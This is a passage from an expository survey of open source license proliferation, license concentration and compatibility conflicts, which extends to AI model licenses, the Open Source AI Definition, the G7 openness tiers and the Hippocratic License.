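The committee defended popularity as a criterion by arguing that people have already worked out what a long-established license means and how to behave under it, and that this shared understanding may even influence judges. This is the same idea as Kahan and Klausner's learning benefits. The committee also backed a web-based "wizard" that volunteers at two Californian universities were building. A developer would enter the features she wanted, such as copyleft with an explicit patent grant, and see which approved licenses came closest.

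Diane Peters, a committee member and the general counsel of the Open Source Development Labs, insisted that the committee wanted to steer people toward a smaller group of licenses and had never meant to eliminate any (Galli, 2006, *Open-Source Licenses Get Categorized, Not Ranked*). She worried more about companies that called their licenses open source without asking OSI, and gave the SugarCRM Public License as an example.

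### What happened to the list afterwards

Few stewards retired their licenses. In *license committee*, a message to the same mailing list, McCoy Smith (2012), another former member, wrote that stewards had retired four licenses by the time of the report and that he didn't think they had retired many more since. The fourth, the MITRE license, was a late addition, as the July draft still listed it as non-reusable. Smith had the impression that OSI had added fewer new licenses since 2006, but he wasn't sure the report was the reason.

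By 2008 Russ Nelson, an OSI board member who had sat on the committee, wanted to start again with two tiers, "recommended" and "compliant". The columnist Matt Asay objected that the market had already solved the problem. He reported that 88% of projects on SourceForge, then a leading site for hosting code, used the GPL, the less restrictive LGPL, or BSD. He guessed that 95% of all projects used fewer than 5% of the licenses.

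Wheeler (2008), in *FLOSS License Proliferation*, accepted Asay's figures but not his conclusion. Wheeler had been trying to get the program CVC3 packaged for the Fedora operating system. Its license was nearly the standard BSD text, but with an added clause that, as he read it, could make anyone who passed on a copy pay the developers' legal bills. Fedora's lawyers were unenthusiastic. Such licenses are rare, but one can make a particular program unusable and cause problems for other programs that depend on it. Wheeler's example was Scratch, which was built on an older system, Squeak. Scratch's packagers ran into trouble because the Squeak project had made licensing mistakes and spent years trying to undo them.

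He blamed developers' inexperience. They choose a license at the start of a project, when they know least, and this decision is the hardest to reverse because changing it may require every contributor's agreement. The people who most needed a short list of recommended licenses were newcomers who had never heard of license proliferation.

The list of approved licenses kept growing. OSI's *Top Open Source licenses in 2025* lists the 20 approved licenses whose pages drew the most views that year, and several of them, including version 3 of the GPL and the PostgreSQL license, are missing from the 2006 report. In January 2023, FOSS Force (2023) reported that an OSI working group had recommended changes to how people submit licenses, the standards for approving them, and the license categories.

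*Intolerance Copyleft Definition* (2023), an essay by the lawyer Kyle Mitchell, points out that OSI has for years also declined to approve some licenses because of license proliferation. OSI's list of approved licenses therefore leaves out some that meet its definition, and a license missing from the list has not necessarily failed points 5 or 6 of that definition.

### Which licenses developers use

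Three sets of figures, from different hosting sites and methods, show how the use of licenses was distributed. *Google Code vs License Proliferation* (2008), a post by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, gives figures for Google Code, which let developers choose from a short list of licenses. GitHub (2015) counted the licenses on its own site. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects*, searched 131 million projects, nearly all public projects, for license files and matched their texts to known licenses.

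| Year | Projects counted | Largest shares of licensed projects | Effective number of licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Google Code | GPL 42.6%, Apache 25.8% | at most 4.0 |
| 2015 | GitHub | MIT 44.7%, GPLv2 13.0%, Apache 11.2% | 4.1 to 4.5 |
| 2026 | Nearly all public code | MIT 65% | 1.8 to 2.4 |

The effective numbers are ranges because the sources don't break down every share. For 2008, the squares of the two shares shown add up to 0.248, and other licenses can only increase that sum, so the effective number can't exceed about 4. For 2026, MIT's share alone limits it to at most 1 / 0.65² = 2.4. For 2015, GitHub's percentages add up to 104, so the calculation rescales them to 100. The lower figure treats GitHub's "Other" category, 15.7% of projects, as a single license, and the higher one assumes that every project in it has a different license.

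GitHub's figure is almost the same as the 4.2 for Creative Commons in 2015, although Creative Commons offered six licenses and software developers could choose from dozens. The number of licenses available made little difference to how widely people's choices were spread.

Use then seems to have become even more concentrated, although some of the drop since 2015 may come from the change of method. The leading license also changed. Wheeler wrote in 2008 that most free software was under the GPL, but RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026) estimates that permissive licenses overtook copyleft between 2014 and 2017. In RedMonk's data, permissive licenses covered 82% of licensed GitHub projects in 2022 and 73% in 2025. RedMonk suspects that the fall reflects a smaller sample, since data from package repositories, where developers publish code for others to install, show no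 such fall.

These percentages leave out projects without a license. Jahanshahi and colleagues found that 83% of public projects have none, which by default gives other people no clear right to reuse the code. Counting "no license" as another choice lowers the effective number to about 1.4. Earlier studies put the unlicensed share at 10.5% and 21%, but they covered popular or packaged software, and many other public projects are homework or abandoned experiments.

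### Why so few licenses won

The committee's categories are a poor explanation for why projects concentrated on a few licenses, because that happened first. SourceForge's tens of thousands of projects used only 24 licenses in early 2005, and the committee built its "popular" group from statistics on existing use. RedMonk similarly argued in 2008 that consolidation had begun well before Google Code opened. The categories also cannot explain the move from the GPL to MIT, since both licenses were in the popular group.

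The ISC license is a good test of this explanation. It does not appear in the 2006 report, yet Jahanshahi and colleagues found it the third most common license, after MIT and Apache 2.0. RedMonk traces its success to npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages, whose setup command used to fill in ISC unless the developer typed something else. Millions of developers probably never deliberately chose it. ISC is 31 times as common among packages as on GitHub.

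Menus have weaker effects than defaults. In 2013 GitHub launched a site that explains licenses and added a license picker to the page for creating a project. The share of projects with a license jumped and then resumed its decline (Willis 2015, *GitHub unveils its Licenses API*). The three licenses featured most prominently on the site, MIT, Apache and GPLv2, were also the most chosen. But GitHub found that each license's share stayed fairly steady apart from that jump, so the picker seems to have reflected existing preferences more than it shaped them. Willis thought GitHub had misdiagnosed the problem. SourceForge and Google Code required a license at setup, but GitHub let people skip the question.

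Companies also influenced which licenses developers used. In 2008 Google Code stopped accepting the MPL for new projects, citing license proliferation. Only 2.7% of projects there used the MPL, and RedMonk doubted that proliferation was the whole reason. Businesses tend to prefer Apache 2.0 to MIT because it deals with patents, and RedMonk attributes Apache's rise to about 30% by 2022 partly to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body founded in 2015 that favored it. Companies also create licenses. In 2021 Elasticsearch left Apache 2.0 for terms that stopped others from selling it as a managed service, and in 2024 it added the AGPL, a copyleft license that OSI approves. RedMonk found such "source available" licenses too rare to measure, though a few important products use them.

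Jahanshahi and colleagues start from the idea that developers who don't know or care how licenses differ tend to pick one they have already come across, often from collaborators or from others who write in the same programming language. Their data fit this idea in one respect, since projects in C strongly favor copyleft while permissive licenses dominate overall. Familiarity is a form of Kahan and Klausner's network benefits, and it explains why any group of developers ends up with a few licenses.

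A pure network effect doesn't easily explain why the GPL lost its lead, because it should have kept the GPL on top. Newcomers probably arrived through different channels. Jahanshahi and colleagues found that projects with copyleft licenses are more likely to keep them, so the shift must have come largely from new projects. Many of those were in JavaScript, where MIT and ISC were the custom. Familiarity probably explains why use concentrates on a few licenses, but which ones probably depends more on tools, defaults and company preferences.

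The law professor Robert Gomulkiewicz (2009) asks in the title of *Open Source License Proliferation* whether the growing number of licenses is "hopeless confusion" or "helpful diversity". He had a stake in the answer, because he had submitted a new license, the Simple Public License, to OSI, and he built the article around that experience, according to Gallagher Law Library's *Faculty Publication on Open Source Software Licenses* (2009). The Simple Public License was not among the 58 in 2006, but OSI now has a page for it. Anyone may alter the license's text, but not under the same name, a rule much like the one Creative Commons applies to its trademark.

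Gomulkiewicz saw advantages and drawbacks in having many licenses, and there is evidence for both. RedMonk defended licenses such as the MPL, whose copyleft applies file by file, because large communities had formed around them. Those communities would have lost something if only the GPL and Apache licenses had remained. It is harder to see what anyone would have lost without the 24 licenses that only their authors could use. Most of the benefit seems to have come from a few distinct kinds of license, and most of the confusion from minor variants of each kind.

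### OSI's definition of open source AI

OSI's license list could not settle whether an AI model is open source, because a model's license does not show whether its developer has published the training data. In October 2024 OSI released the Open Source AI Definition, which requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. The developer must publish the weights and training code, and must either release the training data or describe in detail how it put the data together.

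The definition requires OSI-approved licenses for the code and "OSI-approved terms" for the weights. *OSI AI* (2024), another of Mitchell's essays, objects to that wording because it makes OSI's approval part of the test. The original Open Source Definition never mentioned OSI, whose approval was supposed to recognize licenses that were already open. Either way, a license with use restrictions fails, since it does not leave people free to use the model as they like.

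Few developers have met the definition. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. RedMonk's 2026 *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* describes adoption as minimal. Of the 40 downloadable models in its sample, 20 had OSI-approved licenses, but none qualified as open source AI. Some developers do publish their models' data and code, including the research institute Ai2 with OLMo and EleutherAI with Pythia, but RedMonk did not consider these models competitive with the ones it tracked.

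The models in RedMonk's sample are split evenly between OSI-approved and other licenses, whereas restrictive licenses are very rare in software. The effective number for these two groups is exactly 2, the maximum possible. OSI's rule against use restrictions, which became a norm for code, has not become one for leading models.

In May 2026 ministers of the G7 countries approved a vocabulary that takes account of this split. OSI helped draft it over three months. The G7 text is not binding and sorts models into four tiers:

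- Open Source AI with Open Data: everything is public under an open source license, including the full training data.
- Open Source AI: the same, except that a developer may describe data that it legally or technically cannot share.
- Open Weights AI: the weights and the code needed to run the model are public under an open source license.
- Weights Available AI: these are public too, but the license restricts use, for example by purpose, country or commercial activity.

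A single use restriction puts a model in the G7's lowest tier, however much data its developer publishes. For examples of open source licenses, the G7 refers readers to OSI's list and the GNU project's. The G7 uses "open-weight" more narrowly than is common, since the term ordinarily covers both of the lower tiers. OSI's *Open Source Initiative Helps G7 Deliver Vision On AI Openness* (2026) notes that the G7 also accepts fewer reasons for withholding training data than OSI's definition does.

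OSI published *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* on 16 September 2026, during a public argument over whether open-weight models are safe. OSI welcomes these models because people can run them on their own hardware, fine-tune them and avoid dependence on one provider. But people who have only the weights can't fully study a model or find out why it gives a particular answer. OSI cites a study in which researchers added new information to OLMo's training data and watched the model memorize or forget it, which they could not have done with the weights alone. Its criticism of open weights is about the missing data and code, and doesn't address license terms.

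On 1 December, OSI's *ATO 2026* (2026) noted that Gabriel Toscano, OSI's Open Source AI Fellow, had spoken about the state of open source AI at the All Things Open conference. OSI's website still listed the definition as version 1.0. Toscano had earlier searched Hugging Face for models with "open" in their name or description and found 20,069. Apache 2.0 was the most common OSI-approved license among them, followed by MIT, according to *open source ai discovery*. Creative Commons attribution licenses were also common, although Creative Commons recommends against using its licenses for software.

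## When licenses cannot be combined

When two licenses are incompatible, it is nearly always because one requires something the other forbids. Larger companies complained about these conflicts to OSI's committee in 2006.

### A test for conflicts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, break each license into terms and mark each term as something the user can, cannot or must do. Suppose a lab combines two works and compares the marks for one term, such as allowing commercial use by others:

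| First license | Second license | Result for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| can | can | can |
| can | must | must |
| can | cannot | cannot |
| must | cannot | no lawful result |

A license that merely permits a use can be combined with one that forbids it. The MIT license lets people sell a work and a noncommercial license does not, so a lab can publish a work that combines material under both, but nobody may sell it. The lab can't publish a work that combines GPL and noncommercial material, because the GPL requires it to pass on the right to sell and the noncommercial license forbids sale.

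Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, built a program that checks whole projects. Each license has a list C of the licenses it accepts for works that derive from it. The lab can publish a combination of n works only if some license is on every list:

C(L₁) ∩ C(L₂) ∩ … ∩ C(Lₙ) ≠ ∅

Checking works two at a time can miss a conflict among three. This can happen when owners offer their work under a choice of two licenses. If the first work is available under license X or Y, the second under Y or Z, and the third under X or Z, every pair can be combined under a shared license, but no single license covers all three.

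Most of these duties apply only when somebody publishes the work. A company can mix GPL code with incompatible code on its own machines without breaking either license if it never distributes the result. Since version 4.0, even the Creative Commons no-derivatives licenses let people make adaptations, as long as they don't share them.

The test also assumes that everyone agrees on what the clauses mean. *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer* (2024), an interview study of lawyers who handle software licenses, describes how parties can read an ambiguous term differently. A program can report that two readings clash, but only a court can decide which is right.

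### Mixing Creative Commons works

The six Creative Commons licenses form 21 pairs if each license also counts as a pair with itself. Creative Commons' *4.4 Remixing CC-Licensed Work* has a chart of the pairs that people may remix and share:

| | BY | BY-SA | BY-NC | BY-NC-SA | BY-ND | BY-NC-ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BY | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| BY-SA | | yes | no | no | no | no |
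| BY-NC | | | yes | yes | no | no |
| BY-NC-SA | | | | yes | no | no |
| BY-ND | | | | | no | no |
| BY-NC-ND | | | | | | no |

Of the 21 possible pairs of licenses, counting each license paired with itself, 8 can be combined and 13 cannot. The no-derivatives option causes 11 of the 13 failures, because nobody may share an adaptation of a work under that option, even one that mixes it with a work under the same license. Only 4 of the 15 pairs of different licenses can be combined.

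The list test gives the same answer. A second Creative Commons chart shows which licenses people may put on an adaptation, depending on the original work's license. BY allows all six, while BY-SA and BY-NC-SA each allow only themselves. BY-NC allows the three licenses with a noncommercial condition, and the two no-derivatives licenses allow none. BY-SA and BY-NC have no allowed license in common, so material under the two cannot be combined in an adaptation.

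Creative Commons allows some choices that it doesn't recommend, such as putting a BY license on an adaptation of a BY-NC photograph. The new license then covers only what the adapter added, and the ban on commercial use still applies to the photograph. The test works only if such choices count as refusals. Otherwise somebody could put BY-SA on a mix of BY-SA and BY-NC material, and people would think they could sell all of it.

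Share-alike and noncommercial terms can work together in one license, but they conflict when they are in separate licenses. Suppose Anna publishes a drawing under BY-SA, Ben publishes a photograph under BY-NC-SA, and a student makes a collage of the two. Anna's license requires the student to release the collage under terms that let anyone sell it, but Ben's requires terms that forbid selling it, as Creative Commons' *Wiki/cc license compatibility* explains. The student therefore can't share the collage, even though Anna and Ben both chose share-alike because they wanted people to keep sharing.

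Creative Commons could have removed this conflict by letting people release adaptations of BY-SA works under BY-NC-SA. Ten pairs of licenses could then be combined instead of eight. But anyone could then improve a BY-SA encyclopedia and release the result with a ban on commercial use, which many authors chose BY-SA to prevent.

The chart gives every license equal weight, although some are much more common than others. Given the license shares in 2014, two works picked at random could be remixed together about 45% of the time. By 2016 this had risen to about 56%, mainly because BY-NC-ND had become less common. These figures count public domain works as compatible with everything except the no-derivatives licenses. The effective number of licenses was 4.5 in both years, so whether people can combine works depends on which licenses they choose as well as on how many are in use.

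A remix also differs from a collection, in which separate works appear together under their own licenses. One member of the Creative Commons community compared a remix to a smoothie and a collection to a TV dinner. None of the 13 failures prevents anyone from publishing a collection, though a noncommercial work in it still can't be used commercially. The line between the two varies by country, and judges have few firm rules for drawing it.

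### Apache 2.0 and the GPL

The best-known conflict in software is between Apache 2.0 and version 2 of the GPL. Apache 2.0 gives users a license to the contributors' patents and ends that license for anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent. GPLv2 has no such rule. Its section 6 forbids anyone who passes on the code from adding further restrictions, and the Free Software Foundation (FSF), the GPL's steward, considers Apache's termination rule to be one.

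The people behind Apache 2.0 expected it to be compatible with the GPL. In *apache license 2.0 for consideration* (2004), a thread on an OSI mailing list, one participant described the new license as "more clearly compatible with the gpl" than the old one. Another, asked whether that included the patent section, said yes. The FSF disagreed. According to the Apache Software Foundation, the FSF objects to the patent clause and to an indemnification clause, which requires anyone who offers a warranty on the software to protect the contributors from resulting claims. In 2006 Richard Stallman, the FSF's president, recalled that the objections were to the patent clause and a trademark clause.

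The incompatibility affected projects that could not change their license. Most GPL software is under "version 2 or later", which lets users move to a newer version, but the Linux kernel and the version control program git are exceptions. Wheeler pointed out these exceptions in *Relicensing OpenSSL* (2017), a discussion on the news site LWN, in reply to the commenter imgx64. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was about to adopt Apache 2.0, and imgx64 had asked why it would choose a license with this problem over MIT. Wheeler answered that the project was worried about patents.

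The FSF tried to make GPLv3 compatible with Apache 2.0 and nearly gave up. eWEEK's *Are GPLv3 and Apache 2 Incompatible?* quotes the FSF's regret, in the notes to a late draft, "that we will not achieve compatibility". The final version of June 2007 did achieve it, because GPLv3 lists a few kinds of extra terms that a combined work may carry, and these include the Apache clauses.

Developers can put Apache code into a GPLv3 program if they release the result under GPLv3, but they can't release GPLv3 code under Apache 2.0, according to Wikipedia's *Apache License*. The Apache Software Foundation releases everything under Apache 2.0, so it still avoids GPLv3 code. Some projects that use Apache 2.0 get around its older conflict with GPLv2 by offering their code under either MIT or Apache 2.0, so that a GPLv2 project can choose MIT. Others add an exception, first used by the compiler project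 LLVM, that makes the license compatible with GPLv2.

### ZFS and the Linux kernel

ZFS is a file system, which organizes data on disks. Sun Microsystems released it in 2005 under the CDDL, the license that Rosen thought was too close to the MPL. The CDDL requires the source code of any file it covers to stay under the CDDL. The Linux kernel is under GPLv2, which requires any program that includes GPL code to be entirely under the GPL. If ZFS were built into the kernel, its files would have to be only under the CDDL and only under the GPL, so the two share-alike clauses conflict as Anna's and Ben's do.

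Danese Cooper, who had worked on open source at Sun, said in 2006 that the company chose its license partly because the license was incompatible with the GPL. Simon Phipps, Sun's chief open source officer, denied this.

The license conflict has led developers to duplicate work. In 2007, engineers at Oracle began writing Btrfs, a Linux file system with many of the same features as ZFS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which wanted ZFS for its supercomputers, ported it to Linux as a separate module that users install themselves. Kernel developers feel no duty to keep such a module working. In 2019, a new kernel version blocked ZFS from using a function that sped up its checksums, and the ZFS developers had to find another way.

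In 2016 Canonical began shipping its Ubuntu version of Linux with a ready-built ZFS module. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces the GPL, said this violated the license, and Canonical disagreed. No license change has removed the conflict between the CDDL and the GPL. Oracle became steward of the CDDL when it bought Sun in 2010. It could probably publish a new version that permits combination with the GPL, at least for files whose notices do not tie them to version 1.0, but it has not done so. The kernel's developers can't easily change their license either, because thousands of people own parts of the kernel and released them under GPL version 2 only.

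### Wikipedia's change of license

Wikipedia started in 2001, before Creative Commons had any licenses, and adopted the GNU Free Documentation License (GFDL), which the FSF had written for software manuals. The GFDL and CC BY-SA have nearly the same purpose, but each required modified versions to stay under the same license, so Wikipedia and CC BY-SA sites could not copy articles from each other. The GFDL also requires a copy of its own text with every copy of the work. This makes sense for a printed manual, but a teacher who handed out a one-page article had to attach several pages of license.

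Wikipedia had hundreds of thousands of contributors, many of them anonymous, so it could not ask them all for permission. But they had agreed to "version 1.2 or any later version" of the GFDL. In November 2008 the FSF published version 1.3, which gave large public wikis until 1 August 2009 to move their GFDL text to CC BY-SA 3.0. Wikipedia's community voted on the change in spring 2009, with about three-quarters in favor, and the site switched in June.

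The FSF applied the exception to text first published elsewhere only if editors had added it to a wiki before November 2008. Otherwise, anyone could have changed the license of a GFDL manual by pasting it into a wiki.

The repairs for GPLv2 and the GFDL both relied on the phrase "any later version". People who had released their work under those terms had agreed in advance to let the steward fix mistakes. The kernel's developers had refused, understandably, because they did not want the FSF to change their terms. Licensors who include an upgrade clause give up some control in return for a chance of repair. A custom AI license with such a clause still can't be repaired this way if its owner never publishes a second version.

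### Which clauses combine

Prohibitions can usually be combined. If one model's license bans ten uses, another's bans eight, and four uses appear on both lists, a user of the merged model can comply with both by avoiding all 14 banned uses. Requirements to keep notices can also be combined, as can commercial thresholds, since a company that passes either threshold has to contact that model's owner.

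Each added set of terms further limits what people may do with the result and gives them more to read. If two licenses ban "surveillance" but define it differently, both bans apply, and a careful user will avoid anything that either might cover. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, said in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that such restrictions "may be well intended in some cases but are difficult to interpret". Stacking also works only if each license lets people add terms. Duan, Zhao and colleagues compared licenses and found that OpenRAIL-M, the main RAIL license for models, does. GPLv3 allows only a short list of additions, which was included to accommodate licenses like Apache 2.0.

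GPLv3's list of permitted additional terms includes no use restrictions. A developer who combines a GPLv3 model with a RAIL model must therefore pass on the RAIL restrictions under the RAIL license but may not do so under GPLv3. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider this conflict especially awkward for models because many things might count as a model's derivatives, including fine-tuned versions and models trained on its output.

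| Clause | With a different clause of the same kind | With GPL-style copyleft |
|---|---|---|
| Keep notices | Both apply | Usually allowed |
| Banned uses | The lists add up | Conflict |
| Commercial threshold | Both apply | Conflict |
| Share-alike | Conflict, unless one license accepts the other | Conflict, unless one license accepts the other |
| Ban on improving other models | Usually conflict | Conflict |

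The last row comes from Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 license forbids using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 and its derivatives, and the license for Llama 3 has a similar clause. Developers can average the weights of two models only if the models have the same internal structure, and usually both are fine-tuned versions of one original. To move abilities from one family to another, they generally have one model write text and train the other on it, which the clause forbids. If two families both had such a clause, developers could not train either one on the other's output.

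Meta relaxed the rule in 2024. Since Llama 3.1, developers may use the output to train other models, but any such model they distribute must have a name that begins with "Llama". If another company made the same demand for its own name, a model trained on output from both companies' models could not meet both requirements.

The reach of such clauses is also uncertain. SmolLM's developers trained the small model SmolLM-360M-Instruct partly on conversations that Llama 3.1 generated. According to Duan, Zhao and colleagues, this might count as distillation (training one model to imitate another) and make SmolLM a derivative of Llama. Others argue that Llama's license doesn't apply because the training used Llama's outputs, not the model itself. The developers released SmolLM under Apache 2.0, and its documentation does not mention Llama's use restrictions.

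### Merging three models

Suppose the medical lab wants to summarize discharge notes from Vietnam and Taiwan. It finds PhoBERT, a language model for Vietnamese, and CKIP-Transformers, which handles Chinese, and it picks MPT-Chat to write the summaries. It wants to build all three into one system and publish that. Duan, Zhao and colleagues used these models in their own tests, in pairs. Their licenses accept the following:

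| Model | License | Accepted for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| PhoBERT | AGPL-3.0 | AGPL-3.0 |
| CKIP-Transformers | GPL-3.0 | GPL-3.0, AGPL-3.0 |
| MPT-Chat | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |

The first two models share one license, AGPL-3.0, so the lab could publish a combination of those two under it. MPT-Chat's list has nothing in common with theirs. The lab therefore has to replace one of the models, and it tries three substitutes for MPT-Chat:

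- Command R+ is under CC BY-NC 4.0, without share-alike. This doesn't help, because the AGPL forbids adding the ban on commercial use.
- A model under OpenRAIL-M fails for the same reason, since it brings a list of banned uses.
- A model under Apache 2.0 works. The lab publishes the system under AGPL-3.0 and keeps the Apache notices.

The lab could instead give up the two copyleft models and combine Command R+, an OpenRAIL-M model and an Apache 2.0 model under terms that ban commercial use and every use on the OpenRAIL-M list. But then it couldn't sell the result to hospitals, which was the point of building it. The AGPL version would allow sales, but the lab couldn't add its ban on denying insurance coverage.

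This answer assumes that the three models count as one work. If the lab keeps them as separate files under their own licenses, and a small program passes text from one to the next, it can argue that it has published a collection of separate works. ZFS takes this approach on Linux, and it would leave the same kind of doubt here. A lab that averages the weights of several models can't make this argument, because nobody can separate the parts again.

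The lab could also sell access without publishing anything. Duan, Zhao and colleagues tested this case with their program. For PhoBERT and CKIP-Transformers together, it warned that a lab selling the combination as an online service must disclose the source. It gave no such warning when the lab sold only the text the system generated, or when the lab offered an unmodified copy of PhoBERT as a service. The program reported an error for a paid service built on MPT-Chat and Command R+, but none for selling their output. These licenses were not written for models, and they do not restrict generated text.

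The program probably gives too many warnings. To catch every possible risk, it applies software terms broadly, so that "source code" can include weights. It gives fewer warnings when this setting is off.

### How common the conflicts are

The same research group had reviewed the wider practice in Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*. They compared the clauses of the most widely used model licenses and looked for violations in real repositories on Hugging Face. They found three kinds of noncompliance:

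- Mismatch: the developer puts a software or Creative Commons license on a model, although its terms don't fit.
- Proliferation: the developer of a derivative breaks a copyleft condition, or inherits copyleft conditions that are inconsistent with each other. The word has a different meaning here from OSI's.
- Conflict: the terms of the materials that went into a model contradict each other or the license that its developer chose.

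In May 2025, Hugging Face had 9,730 models under CC BY-NC 4.0, a license written for creative works. That was more than it had under the Llama 2 license, and 770 of them had at least a thousand downloads. Duan, Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers choose CC BY-NC because software licenses offer no way to forbid commercial use. One of their examples of conflicting licenses is MixLoRA, which was released under Apache 2.0. Its developers built it on Llama 2, which has Meta's own license, and trained it on a dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0. Someone who reads only the Apache label would think that commercial use is allowed.

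Duan, Du and colleagues argue that license violations spread to later models and are hard to fix, because nobody has a full record of which models descend from which. They propose a set of modular licenses, called ModelGo, to address this. They answer three objections: that copyright may not cover models at all, that a license can't bind someone who never agreed to it, and that a model trained on another model's output is not a derivative of it. If the first two objections are right, much of the noncompliance has no legal consequence, but the licenses are still no clearer for a company that wants to obey them.

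The group's own figures suggest that merging is a small part of the problem. On Hugging Face, about 50% of the recorded links between models are fine-tunes, 33% are adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behavior), 10% are versions compressed to run on cheaper hardware, and 4% are merges. Most derivatives have one parent model. Their license conflicts usually come from the training data or from a developer releasing a new version of a restricted model under a looser license.

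Wang and colleagues tried to count conflicts across whole chains of reuse. They started from 12,180 GitHub projects that load models from Hugging Face and traced these to 3,988 models and 708 datasets. In 52% of the chains, at least one work had a more permissive license than something it depended on.

This figure is easy to misread because it includes projects without any license, and projects under MIT that use a model under Apache 2.0, which most lawyers regard as compatible if the Apache notices stay in place. Many of the projects also contain only a line of code that downloads the model, and do not distribute it. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to the developers, who confirmed 11 and had fixed 8 of those by the time the researchers wrote their paper. The confirmed conflicts were not trivial, though. Six involved AI-specific licenses such as Llama 2's, and one affected model had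 more than 107 million downloads.

The license conflicts that troubled software developers matter less for models because few popular models use copyleft licenses. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of the 425 with a stated license, 307 had permissive licenses and 106 had acceptable-use policies, mostly as part of custom licenses. Any models under the GPL are among the remaining 12.

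The more common problem is a clash between a permissive license and a separate list of banned uses. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models, which make up 19% of the 500, mostly under Apache 2.0. Its usage policy restricts what people do with them, but neither the license nor the models' documentation mentions the policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions for passing on the work, so Chae and colleagues conclude that it leaves no room for the policy. A user can follow both documents without difficulty, but one who follows only the license has probably done nothing wrong and may never learn that the policy exists.

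Permissive licenses avoid most conflicts because they impose few conditions. They can be combined with nearly any license, including a stricter one on the next version, but developers can't use them to forbid particular uses. Restrictive licenses do allow this, and the easiest way for a downstream developer to escape the resulting conflicts is to drop the restrictions. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this happened in 35.5% of the cases where an application adopted a model.

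## Two license sets built from optional modules: the Hippocratic License and ModelGo

The only use restriction Creative Commons offers is its noncommercial option, but two other license sets offer more. The Hippocratic License, written for software, has 16 optional modules, most of which bar certain users, such as armies or fossil fuel companies. ModelGo, a set of licenses from the National University of Singapore for AI models, has five options, one of which requires responsible use. Few developers have adopted either.

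### The "Good, not Evil" clause

Software licenses restricted use long before anyone made the restrictions optional. In the 1990s the programmer Bruce Perens came across the University of California's license for SPICE, a circuit simulator, which barred the South African police from using it. Apartheid was over by then and the force had Black officers, but the ban still applied. In *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*, Perens recalls that the outdated ban led him to write rules against discrimination into the guidelines of Debian, a version of Linux. Those guidelines became the Open Source Definition, and his rules are now its points 5 and 6.

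The best-known restriction of this kind is in the JSON license, which the programmer Douglas Crockford made by adding one sentence to the MIT license: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." He put it on several popular tools, including JSON-java, a library for reading a common data format. Fontana (2017) writes in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016* that it is unclear whether Crockford meant the sentence as a joke, a political statement or both. Crockford refused many requests to remove it, though he boasted of giving IBM and its "customers, partners, and minions" permission to use one of his tools for evil. The GNU Project's *Various Licenses and Comments about Them*, maintained by the Free Software Foundation, classifies the license as nonfree. The foundation acknowledges that the restriction may be unenforceable but does not presume that it is.

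For years the Apache Software Foundation let its projects use JSON-java anyway. In October 2016 a participant on its legal mailing list complained that the license was hindering adoption of Apache software, and the foundation banned it the next month. In *JSON License and Apache Projects*, Jagielski (2016), Apache's vice president for legal affairs, admitted that users had raised no real "outcry" and said the reason was that OSI had not approved the license. Projects that already used JSON-java had until 30 April 2017 to replace it.

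Crockford later changed his mind, and in 2022 JSON-java's maintainer moved the library to the public domain at Crockford's request. Several people in the discussion of that change, *update copyright*, asked for a standard text such as CC0 because some countries' laws don't define the public domain. Older copies kept the old terms. Ten months after the switch, Roque (2023) found in *JSON license* that 473 plugins for Jenkins, a tool for building software, depended on the library, and at least 67 of them relied directly on nonfree versions.

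### How the Hippocratic License works

Software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke released the first Hippocratic License in 2019. Its only restriction banned uses that knowingly harm underprivileged people. Perens sympathized with the aim but thought the wording contradicted itself. He argued that the losers of a just war become underprivileged, and so does a company that loses its business to a free program. He also doubted that a court would enforce such terms through copyright.

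Version 3.0, or HL3, came out in October 2021 and was meant to answer objections of this kind. The Organization for Ethical Source, a nonprofit that Ehmke co-founded, produced it with a legal nonprofit, Corporate Accountability Lab, whose attorney Sameeul Haque wrote the text. Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* (2021) explains that the strongest ethical licenses had covered narrow subjects, while broader ones risked being unenforceable. Haque therefore took most of the core conditions from United Nations human rights agreements and reworded them to fit companies too.

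The full text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v3.0*, has 12 core prohibitions and two core duties. The prohibitions cover killing, forced labor, torture, discrimination, arbitrary arrest and interference with workers' right to organize, among other things. The duties are equal pay for equal work, and reasonable hours with paid holidays. Every version of the license contains these. An owner can then add any of 16 modules:

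| Subject | Modules |
|---|---|
| Environment | Carbon Underground 200 (a list of fossil fuel companies), Ecocide, Extractive Industries |
| Places and governments | Taliban, Myanmar, Xinjiang, BDS (targets of the movement to boycott Israel) |
| Force and surveillance | Military Activities, Law Enforcement, Mass Surveillance |
| Labor and supply chains | U.S. Tariff Act (forced labor), Social Auditing, Workers on Board of Directors, Supply Chain Transparency |
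| Other | Media (promotion of extreme violence), Copyleft |

A website called the license builder explains each clause in plain language and assembles the chosen text. It also supplies a label showing which modules apply, such as "HL3-ECO" for a license with the Ecocide module.

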